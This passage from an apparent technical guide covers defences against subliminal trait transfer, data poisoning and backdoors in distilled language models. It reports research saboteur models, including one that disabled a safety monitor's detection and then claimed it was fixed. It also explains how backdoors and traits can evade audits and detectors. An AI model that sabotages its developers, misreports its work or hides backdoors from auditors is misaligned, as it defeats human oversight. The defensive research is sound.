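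A clean result from a filter is informative only to the extent that the filter behaves differently on good and bad data. The ordinary judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset but at most 1.2% of any poisoned one, so a developer who chose the dataset with the fewest flags would have chosen a poisoned one.

The shop can measure this difference by planting known faults in a copy of its data. If its judge finds 195 of 200 planted refund errors and none among the 50,000 real answers, the real answers probably contain very few refund errors of that kind. This test would not show whether the real answers favour one manufacturer's chairs.

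## Choosing teachers and training methods

A developer who can't tell from a teacher's answers whether it has a hidden preference can still set up the training so that less of any such preference reaches the student. The developer usually chooses the teacher first, then the questions, the form of the answers, and the training method. Several of the training methods work only against a trait that the developer can name, which is a serious restriction because a developer who knew the trait could test for it directly.

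### The teacher's base model

Choosing a teacher with a different base model is the simplest defence against the effect in the owl experiments, and it also worked in a harder test. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B each write 40,000 number lists while prompted to love owls. Each student then trained on the 10,000 lists that, according to its own probabilities, best fitted an owl-loving prompt. Students named owls in 7% to 29% of answers when the lists came from their own model, but in about 2% or less when they came from another. When the teachers were malicious, the Qwen student gave malicious answers 45% of the time after training on Qwen's lists and less than 1% of the time after training on lists from the other models.

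Using a teacher from a different model family protects less when the teacher writes ordinary prose. Phantom Transfer crossed model families, and Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that a preference can too. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on answers from Qwen3-30B, which is better at mathematics. They told the teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants, collected its answers to chat requests and olympiad problems, and removed every answer that mentioned the animal or that a judging model flagged. After training on the remaining answers, the student still named the animal 34% of the time.

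More complicated traits seem to transfer less easily between base models. Prasanna and colleagues also used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, such as a slight bias towards Russia's interests, and to deny it. They trained students on these models' answers to chat requests and then asked the students about their hidden goals. At the most revealing point in training, students made from Llama-3.3-70B described the quirk in 65% of answers on average, compared with 18% for students made from Llama-3.1-8B. The gap suggests that much less of the quirk passed to the 8B students, although the test measured whether students described the quirk, not whether they acted on it.

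Students made from Llama-3.1-70B, however, reached 63%. That model had the same pre-training as Llama-3.3-70B but different later training. A developer should therefore check whether two models come from the same pre-training run, since a different version number offers little protection.

### Learning from several teachers

A developer who buys data from several suppliers can compare what each dataset teaches. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) assume that independent datasets for the same task should teach the same skill but have different faults. They fine-tune a separate teacher on each dataset, all from the same base model. The teachers then answer the training questions together using consensus decoding, which builds each answer one token at a time and keeps only what the teachers agree on. A fresh copy of the base model is then trained on these answers.

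The simplest rule gives each token v the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(v) = min_i p_i(v) / Σ_u min_i p_i(u)

Suppose two teacher models are recommending a chair, and the first model's supplier has planted a preference for an invented brand, Velm. The first teacher assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "Velm", 0.25 to "oak" and 0.15 to "pine". The second assigns 0.02, 0.58 and 0.40. Taking the lower probability for each word gives 0.02, 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to 0.42. Dividing by that total gives "Velm" a probability of about 5%, whereas averaging the two teachers would give it 31%.

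Another rule is based on how each teacher's fine-tuning changed the base model's probabilities. If all the teachers raised a token's probability, or all lowered it, the rule applies the smallest change. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability. In the experiments, this rule removed unwanted behaviour more thoroughly than the minimum rule, which kept slightly more of the wanted behaviour.

In a test of subliminal learning with Qwen3-8B, two datasets taught the habit of ending answers with a joke. Each also contained number lists from a model with a preference for pandas or eagles. The final student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, while its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 percentage points in total.

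The method needs more sources to teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour, so it can work even when most of the datasets aren't clean. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, all four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The rule required unanimity, so the one clean teacher could block the bad advice. Across this test and two others with fewer bad teachers, students classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model, and gave bad advice in at most 5% of medical answers. The bad teachers all trained on the same data with different random seeds, which made the problem simpler than it would be with four real suppliers.

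Requiring all teachers to agree also removes useful skills that one teacher left out. When only three of four teachers taught the joke, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. Requiring only three teachers to agree restored it in 104. But this looser rule also lets through faults that three teachers share. With three bad medical teachers, 36 of 80 answers were bad.

Narang and colleagues warn that one actor could pose as several suppliers. Honest suppliers can cause a similar problem. If the furniture shop bought answers from three resellers that rented the same teacher model, the three datasets could share that model's faults and should count as one source. The developer also has to pay to train every teacher and run them all to write the new answers, although the finished product is a single model.

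### The questions and the number of answers

Open-ended questions leave a teacher more room to express a trait, as the Phantom Transfer experiments showed. Prasanna and colleagues found that olympiad mathematics alone transferred little of an animal preference from Qwen to Llama. To get a clear effect, they had to use chat answers for 60% of the data. This suggests using an untrusted teacher mainly for questions with one checkable answer.

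That advice is much less reliable when teacher and student share a base model. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026) had teacher models that favored a particular animal solve school mathematics problems, and kept only the correct solutions. When Gemma-3-4B trained on solutions from a copy of itself prompted to favor an animal, its probability of naming that animal rose by an average of 13 percentage points. For the other four models tested, the average rise was about one point or less.

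A developer can also collect fewer answers from the teacher and train on each one more times. Prasanna and colleagues compared one pass through 16,000 answers with 16 passes through 1,000, keeping the amount of training the same. The preference fell from 34% to 2%, with no loss in mathematics. They suspect that a student trained repeatedly on the same text memorises the wording and learns less of the faint pattern across many answers, but they aren't sure. Using fewer answers also seemed to reduce transfer in their experiments with hidden quirks, though they don't yet know how general the effect is.

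Training repeatedly on a smaller dataset takes little effort and requires no knowledge of the trait, and people can read a larger share of the data before training. It may be the wrong response to deliberate poisoning, though. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about a sixteenth of the planted examples, but the student would train on each of them 16 times.

A trusted model can also reword the data. When the student's own base model reworded only the questions, the preference fell from 34% to 22% and accuracy in mathematics stayed at about 77%. Rewording the answers a few paragraphs at a time lowered the preference to 11% and accuracy to 73%. Rewording whole answers at once lowered them to 5% and 53%, partly because the rewritten solutions were often much shorter. A solution's wording evidently helps make it useful for training. Replacing 5% to 20% of the teacher's answers with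 the trusted model's own reduced both the preference and the gain in mathematics.

### Text or probabilities

A teacher's full next-token probabilities usually transfer more of its traits, wanted and unwanted, than its sampled text does. Dubiński and colleagues found this with the random network. In preliminary tests, Prasanna and colleagues found that training on the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens passed on more of the hidden quirks.

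Probabilities are also harder to filter than sampled text. Suppose a teacher recommends an oak chair but gave the brand name "Velm" a probability of 0.30. A filter that checks only the answer's text finds no brand name, but the student still learns the 0.30 probability. Prasanna and colleagues switched to sampled text for this reason when they tested whether a quirk could survive the removal of every visible example of it.

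Sampled text is the better default when the teacher is untrusted. Training on the teacher's output probabilities makes more sense when the developer trained the teacher and knows its history, as was the case for NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron model.

### Keeping the student close to its base model

Yanagisawa and colleagues developed a training method that doesn't require the developer to know the trait. They call it liminal training, and it adds a penalty when the student's predictions move away from those of its base model:

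loss = −log p_S(x) + λ(t) · KL(p_base ‖ p_S)

The weight λ(t) is 1 throughout the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The student can still learn the task, but can't move far from its starting point in the early steps. In one test, a teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and a student with ordinary training answered English questions in French 75% of the time, averaged over training. Liminal training kept this at 5.5%, the same as before training. Applying the penalty only in the last pass was less effective, leaving the rate at 39%.

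The method reduces the gain in task performance. In that test, accuracy in school mathematics rose from 29% to 52% with the method and to 59% with ordinary training. In the animal tests, which used five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the method cut the average rise in the preference from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. It also cut the average gain in mathematics from 23.0 points to 22.2, but Llama-3-8B lost about 7 points of its gain.

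Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to test misalignment but couldn't get their models to acquire it reliably, so the evidence covers only preferences and style. The method also assumes a sound base model. If the base model has a backdoor, staying close to it helps preserve the backdoor.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the unwanted trait by adding a system prompt such as "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples. The developer then trains as usual and leaves the prompt out when the model is deployed.

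Adding a prompt that asks for a behavior during training can keep a model from learning to do it all the time, because training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. Suppose a model is trained on Spanish answers and gives the first word of one a probability of 0.01. The loss on that word is about 4.6. If a prompt asking for Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1, so training on that word barely changes the weights. The model may learn to speak Spanish when asked, which it could already do, without learning to speak it all the time.

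In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added a prompt calling for Spanish to the training data, the trained model answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. Training on data such as insecure code can make a model broadly harmful, so they also added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to such data. This almost eliminated the broader harm in GPT-4.1 and greatly reduced it in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B, but the models still wrote insecure code.

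The prompt has to be precise to prevent subliminal learning. GPT-4.1 named owls about 10% of the time before training and 25% after training on number lists generated by a model that loves owls. Prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one that told the model to hate them, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Prasanna and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama-3.3-70B: transfer decreased as the prompt described the preference more exactly. Performance in mathematics hardly changed.

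The developer needs less detail to block a backdoor. Tan and colleagues greatly weakened one with a prompt describing an unusual behaviour that appears when the user's message contains an unusual token. They didn't have to name the trigger or know which examples were poisoned, so a developer who only suspects a backdoor could try such a prompt. However, they tested a single backdoor, and its trigger was an odd string of symbols. A model may not treat the file path and natural phrases that worked so well as triggers in attacks on agents as "unusual".

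Inoculated models did about as well on tests of knowledge and reasoning as models trained on the same data without the prompt. But inoculating against one trait can affect others. For example, GPT-4.1 learned the capital letters less well with the Spanish prompt.

More seriously, the trait may only be dormant. Models inoculated against the effects of insecure code gave harmful answers again under certain system prompts, including "You write secure code". Tests of inoculated models should therefore vary the system prompt.

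### Masking divergence tokens and limiting a known direction

In experiments by Schrodi and colleagues, masking divergence tokens (leaving them out of the student's loss) stopped most of the transfer of animal preferences. To find these tokens, the developer runs the teacher on the training text under different prompts, one for owls and others for different animals, and marks the positions where the most likely next token changes. This requires a good guess at the trait and access to the teacher's probabilities, which most rented models don't provide.

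Removing the positions that change with the prompt probably hurts task performance more for some kinds of data than for others. A list of numbers loses little if a few positions are removed. In a worked solution, changing the prompt might change the choice of method, so removal could discard the steps a student most needs to learn.

A developer who knows the trait can also remove the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to it. In the steering-vector experiments by Blank and colleagues, removing this direction from the teacher while it generated training data worked much better than removing it from the trained student. These experiments used small Qwen and Gemma models, and removing the direction from the teacher requires access to its weights.

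Liu and colleagues instead limit the trait while the student is learning. They use a fixed set of answers to measure how far the student has moved towards the trait since training began. If d is that movement, they add a penalty whenever it leaves a narrow range from a to b:

penalty = λ · [ max(0, d − b)² + max(0, a − d)² ]

In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy on the training task, continuing number lists, fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the owl preference fell from 17.8% to 0.6%, but accuracy fell by more than 4 points.

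Liu and colleagues got an equal reduction in malicious answers from Qwen with a general penalty for moving away from the base model, but accuracy fell by about 12 points. Knowing the trait therefore lets a developer protect the model with much less loss of accuracy. The targeted penalty covers only the direction that the developer measures, and it might stop working with longer training.

Masking requires knowledge of the trait, as does removing a known direction, and inoculation mostly does too. Egan and colleagues write that all existing defences require it, but liminal training and repeating fewer answers don't. Their own method, STIFLE, doesn't either, and the section on testing the trained model covers it.

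### One trusted teacher and one stronger teacher

A team may have a small teacher that it trusts and a stronger one that it doesn't. Prasanna and colleagues call a model trusted if its developers are confident that it isn't strategically hiding misalignment, usually because it is too weak to do so. A trusted model can still have ordinary biases or a planted backdoor, so the team should also know its history.

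Consensus decoding is a poor fit for this pair of teachers because it keeps only what both support, which would remove most of the skill that only the stronger teacher has. A better approach would be to divide the work between them and give the untrusted teacher the tasks where its answers are easiest to check.

The table is for teams that can choose the student's base model. They can combine measures from different rows, but the experiments mostly tested the measures one at a time.

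| Situation | Choice | Must the team know the trait? | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small teacher does the task well enough | Use only the small teacher | No | None for this task |
| The task needs the stronger teacher and has checkable answers | Use its sampled text, check every answer, and choose a student from a different pre-training run | No | Loses the extra information in the probabilities |
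| The task needs the stronger teacher and is open-ended | Do the same where possible, but buy fewer answers and repeat them; have the small teacher reword the questions | No | Little or none in the mathematics tests; repetition may strengthen planted examples |
| The student has to share the stronger teacher's base model | Use liminal training | No | About 1 point of the gain in mathematics on average, 7 in the worst case |
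| The team suspects a particular trait | Name it in an inoculation prompt, or limit its direction during training | Yes | Little in most tests; over 4 points for Llama with a limited direction |
| The team suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger | Try an inoculation prompt that describes an unusual response to an unusual input | Only roughly | Small, but the behaviour may return under another prompt |
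| The student will judge or filter other training data | Keep the stronger teacher's output out of its training | No | A weaker judge |

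## Testing the trained model

A developer who can't confirm that the training data is safe can still test the trained model. Sometimes this is the only option, because many publishers release a model's weights without its training data. Even when the data is available, inspecting it may reveal little, as the Phantom Transfer experiments showed. Tampering directly with the weights leaves the data unchanged, but a fault introduced through either the data or the weights is present in the finished model.

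Behavioural tests, though, only show how a model responds to inputs like the ones tested. Suppose the furniture shop runs 3,000 test conversations and its agent never grants a wrongful refund. If the true rate of wrongful refunds were 0.1%, there would be only a 5% chance of this result, so the rate is probably lower for conversations like those in the test. But if the agent has a backdoor that makes it grant wrongful refunds only after a certain phrase, and no test contains that phrase, the tests won't detect the backdoor.

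An auditor who can only question the model will find a backdoor only if one of the questions happens to contain its trigger. Access to the weights also lets the auditor look for traces of the backdoor that are present even without the trigger.

### Questioning the model

Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to write training data, research code and safety assessments for the next ones, so a model that wanted to harm the company could damage its successors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch such a model.

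The researchers prepared five models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. Two were harmless: that version itself, and a copy with extra training on documents about the principles Claude should follow. The other three were trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The researchers first gave the model a system prompt asking for sabotage and recorded its responses to real internal requests. They then deleted the prompt and the model's private reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on what remained. For two of the three, the prompt asked for sabotage that would be hard to notice, and one of these was also trained on invented documents that supplied a motive. For the third, the prompt asked for as much damage as possible.

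A version of Petri, the automated auditor, produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who reviews Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He got all five right, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless model one below 50%. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the test involved only one human auditor and five models.

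The automated auditor alone exposed only the most destructive saboteur. Its scores for individual transcripts were nearly always right, but the evidence was lost in the averages and the written summary. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.07, which nobody would notice. The harmless models also misbehaved erratically fairly often, which made the saboteurs even harder to distinguish from them. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and any team with an automated auditor can do the same.

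In one transcript, a model asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed. In another, a different model's reasoning included a hidden goal of sabotage and the question of whether refusing an improper request would give it more freedom later.

These saboteurs were a fairly easy case because nobody had trained them to hide. They sometimes did plainly destructive things and sabotaged some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. They also revealed their intentions in their private reasoning, or when the auditor wrote the first words of an answer for them. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that these admissions were partly a by-product of the training method. A more careful saboteur might do only slightly worse work than it could, and no single transcript would show this. The auditor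 would have to compare the saboteur's average results with an honest model's, which the researchers hadn't seen their automated auditors do well. A model that recognised the audit could also behave well until it was over.

A trait that involves no open misbehaviour is harder still, and Petri barely distinguished the Phantom Transfer students from a clean model.

The saboteurs behaved mostly normally on work unrelated to Anthropic, so a general set of questions could have missed them. The shop should therefore test its agent with the system prompt, tools and kinds of request it will have in service. It should also try some unusual formats, because one saboteur, when prompted outside the normal assistant role, completed a sentence about its next deployment with a plan to insert backdoors. Bowman didn't find this during the audit. The instruction to sabotage had been removed from the training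 examples, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up the goal by subliminal learning.

### Comparing activations

An auditor who can run both the original and the fine-tuned model can compare their activations on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Twenty had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six played a word-guessing game. The last was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers.

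The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

δ_j = average over x of [ h_tuned(x, j) − h_original(x, j) ]

Here h(x, j) is the model's middle-layer activations at token j of passage x. They interpreted δ in two ways. First, they found the words that the model associates with it, which for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model then produced a line about cat coffee.

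GPT-5 used these activation results to guess what each model had learned. With the results and five questions to each pair of models, it identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, using fifty questions. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them. It recognised one model's preference for cats, learned from lists of numbers, without asking any questions, but this was the only model in the test that had learned a trait subliminally.

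Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring that subject, even on unrelated text. Cancelling the difference along δ made three small models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

If this explanation is right, mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data should weaken the traces, and the researchers found that it did. Adding 4,000 passages to 40,000 training documents weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general subject. The models still learned the false facts, though a Llama model learned them less well. Broad chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace even without added web text.

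An attacker could therefore hide a trait by adding ordinary data, which many developers already do for legitimate reasons. In the shop's agent, the strongest trace would probably be furniture, and it could easily obscure a slant towards one manufacturer. The comparison is most useful for a model that an outside supplier has narrowly fine-tuned. The auditor doesn't need the version from just before the fine-tuning, because the false facts were still readable in a comparison with an earlier version that had no chat training.

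### Finding a shared direction in the weights

Comparing one model before and after training shows the teacher's trait mixed with everything else the model learned. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, tries to isolate the trait by comparing several students of the same teacher. It assumes that the trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, whereas different tasks teach different skills.

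The auditor has the teacher write m datasets for unrelated tasks and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each. If θ_base is the base model's weights and θ_j the weights after training on dataset j, the update from that dataset is

Δ_j = θ_j − θ_base

The mean update, Δ̄, contains the trait but usually points mostly towards useful skills, since they are what the training is for. The scatter matrix records how the updates vary around their mean:

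S = (1/m) · Σ (Δ_j − Δ̄)(Δ_j − Δ̄)ᵀ

For any direction v of length 1, vᵀSv is the variance of the updates along v. The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

If the directions vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides the mean along each direction by the variance along it, so a small effect that hardly varies can outweigh a large one that varies a lot.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with the trait depending on the first and a skill on the second. Four datasets produce the updates (0.9, 2), (1.1, 2), (0.9, 6) and (1.1, 6). Their mean is (1, 4), which points mostly towards the skill. The variance is 0.01 for the trait and 4 for the skill, and the two vary independently, so

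S⁻¹Δ̄ = (1/0.01, 4/4) = (100, 1)

Scaled to length 1, this is about (1.00, 0.01), or almost exactly the trait.

Egan and colleagues prove a bound on the error. They define the inconsistency of a direction as its variance divided by the square of its mean, which in the example is 0.01 for the trait and 4/16 = 0.25 for the skill. If the trait's inconsistency is at most ρ_T and that of every shared skill is at least ρ_C, then the share of û's squared length that points away from the trait is at most

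(ρ_T / ρ_C)² + a small error term

In the example, the first part of the bound is 0.0016 and the true share is 0.0001. The formula doesn't include the size of the trait, so in theory the method can find a weak trait if the trait is consistent.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, nine animal preferences and ten tasks, which included continuing lists of minerals, answering common-sense questions and summarising news. Transfer varied a good deal. Through the news summaries, the student acquired a love of whales almost completely and a love of giraffes not at all. To test STIFLE on one task, the researchers estimated the trait direction from the other nine and removed it from that task's update Δ:

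θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û

At α = 0 the update is unchanged, and at α = 1 its whole component along û is removed. For each task, some value in this range removed the animal preference with almost no effect on the student's performance. This is good evidence that the direction came from the teacher and not from one task. For the lists, however, "performance" meant only following the format, and the code task had no performance measure.

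The auditor still has to find out what the direction means. Egan and colleagues did this by making α much larger. With α between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal in answer to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Above that range, it produced nonsense. An auditor would therefore notice owls without having thought to test for them. But an α above 1 pushes the weights in the opposite direction to the original trait, and the model also named the animal when asked which one it disliked. So this procedure can reveal the subject of a trait, but not whether the model is for or against it.

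The consistency assumption is the most important and the easiest to break. If the skill values in the example were 3.9 and 4.1 instead of 2 and 6, S⁻¹Δ̄ would be (100, 400), and the method would select the skill. A teacher's habit of answering briefly could be as consistent as a hidden preference. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the method always returns some direction, and they recommend it for screening. They report STIFLE results only for students whose teachers had a trait, so the experiments don't give a false-alarm rate.

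They also argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is less dangerous, because the student won't show it reliably. That is reasonable for a general bias but not for a backdoor, which an attacker designs to appear in only one situation. They haven't tested backdoors but suggest doing so in future work.

Another assumption is that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. This is clearly true when the trait concerns owls and the task is listing minerals. It is less likely for a support agent that gives undeserved refunds, because generosity may be part of how it learned to please customers. The theory also assumes that the effects peculiar to each dataset cancel out in the average. With nine unrelated effects of equal size, the average is still a third as long as each one, which might hide a weak trait. More datasets would help, but each requires another fine-tuning run.

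STIFLE suits a developer whose teacher and student share a base model. The developer can have the teacher write 10,000 short answers for each of several tasks that take little compute, and look for a trait before generating the actual training data. The developer would gain little from using STIFLE with a rented teacher that has a different base model, since subliminal transfer is much weaker between different base models.

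### Backdoors made by editing neurons

An attacker who can write to a model's storage can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, reports backdoors made by editing fewer than ten neurons, small units inside a model's layers. In tests on recorded tasks, one edited model predicted the attacker's command at least 98.6% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. These tests measured what the models would write next, so the attack might succeed less often with an agent acting freely. An edited Qwen model completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

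Two AI agents audited 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. Each had up to two hours per model and could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original version for comparison and no hint of where to look.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
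| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Microsoft describes the threat as detectable by such agents, which is fair but incomplete. An alarm from either agent deserves investigation, but the absence of one is much less informative. Astra never gave a "clean" verdict, and Opus 5.5 gave one to 47 of the edited models. If one downloaded model in a hundred had such an edit, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 would lower the probability that a model was edited only from 1% to about 0.4%. An "edited" verdict from Astra would raise it to about 43%, though this figure depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from a single mistake.

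The researchers also built a simple automatic detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited models were variants of three base models and were made by the same kind of edit. The detector looks partly for features that this edit tends to produce, so it might miss a model that an attacker edited in another way.

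Comparing the weights with an original copy is more reliable. Microsoft advises doing this before deployment and after every update (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas the backdoor technique makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use it.

The shop could compare its stored agent with the version its training run produced, and any difference would be suspicious. A downloaded fine-tuned model is harder to judge because the auditor has to distinguish a malicious edit from the legitimate changes made by fine-tuning. The comparison wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original. It would probably also miss one learned from poisoned data, since training on that data changes weights broadly, as legitimate fine-tuning does. In *Malice in Agentland*,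 a weight-based detector tested on poisoned agents raised false alarms on nearly every harmless task.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Detectors will improve, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would escape every efficient test if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor and then sells customers a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

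A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if, for every efficient test A that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the difference

| Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1] |

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, there are two versions of the definition. In the black-box version, the auditor can only query the model, while in the white-box version, the auditor also sees every weight and all the training data.

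The black-box theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The backdoored model contains a check for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input includes a valid signature. An auditor without the key can't find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, and seeing inputs that others have signed doesn't help the auditor make new ones. However, this construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

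The white-box theorem gives a much stronger guarantee for a much narrower class of models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos( 2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i) ) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random and learns only the weights w_i. A dishonest trainer runs the same program on the same data but draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to the input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. Detecting the pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

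Neither theorem establishes that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof needs a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, which is not true of a pre-trained model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can also learn the secret by subtracting one version from the other.

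More recent proofs cover more kinds of network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor for networks with many layers. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect it, up to a small statistical error. But the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the remaining layers can't stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that give nearly the same output, which is more limited than making an agent run a command. The paper cites earlier work that covers language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, but that technique is far too slow for practical use, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits.

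Someone who can only poison training data has less power than the trainers in these theorems. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If 1,000 labelled emails are enough to teach a model the rule, a defender with 1,000 emails labelled the same way could run the same training and get a model that also applies it. So if the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's model couldn't have learned it either. Experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this.

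The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which the shop wouldn't have until something had gone wrong. The result could then help the shop work out the full rule from the fraudulent messages, which is useful because blocking them one by one would leave the attacker free to write new ones. Kaneko doesn't prove that a defender can detect a backdoor in the first place. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights.

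Goldwasser and colleagues considered protections that don't require detection. A bank could average the model's decisions over many slightly altered copies of each application, which would cancel the effect of a trigger smaller than the alterations. But an attacker who knew the size of the alterations could use a larger trigger, and it isn't obvious what would count as a small random alteration to a customer's email. More training isn't certain to remove the trigger's effect either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs and gradient descent never changes it.

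A customer could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran an agreed program on agreed data. The customer would also have to control the program's random numbers, because the white-box attack changes only those. This could work for a firm that rents computing power and knows exactly what it wants to run. It is much harder when the customer also pays for the trainer's expertise, a case that Goldwasser and colleagues leave open.

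## Recording where data came from and withdrawing it

When a test finds a fault in a model, the developer has to work out which data caused it and which other models learned from the same data. The weights don't contain this information, so the developer needs records from the time of training. These records of the data's lineage show which models and sources produced a dataset and which models later trained on it.

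### What to record

The furniture shop should keep a separate record for each of its 50,000 purchased answers, even if they arrive in one file, because a supplier can switch models halfway through an order.

| Fact | Example | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and exact version | Version 2.3, through a named reseller | Separates answers written before and after a fault appeared |
| Teacher's base model | Unknown | Shows which students share it and so run the greatest risk of subliminal learning |
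| Source of the prompt | A customer's email from March | Finds answers that an outsider could have influenced |
| Settings | System prompt, randomness of sampling, text or probabilities | Lets an investigator repeat the request |
| Filters and edits | Word filter, judging model, paraphrasing model | Finds other models that selected or changed the answer |
| Date and hash | 14 May, with a number computed from the text | Dates the answer and reveals later changes |
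| Models trained on it | Agent versions 5 and 6 | Finds the students to test |

The shop can't fill in the last row when it buys the answer, and changing a signed record later would invalidate the signature. It should therefore keep a separate log of training runs. Each entry identifies the starting weights, every dataset the run used and the finished model. The shop can then search the log for a dataset to find the student models trained on it.

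The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed ledger where people can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. If someone edits a training example, the new version gets its own entry. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run, and a failed check stops the run and leads to an audit.

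The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends that developers record how much of the training mixture comes from each source and protect those figures against tampering. Someone who raised one supplier's share from 5% to 50% could slant a model without changing any of the data.

Detailed records need little storage. At 1,000 bytes each, records for the shop's answers would take up 50 megabytes. *K2-Horizon* sorted 7.75 billion web documents, and records for all of them would still take up less than 8 terabytes. Getting every script and employee to add to the log is harder.

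### How hashes and signatures work

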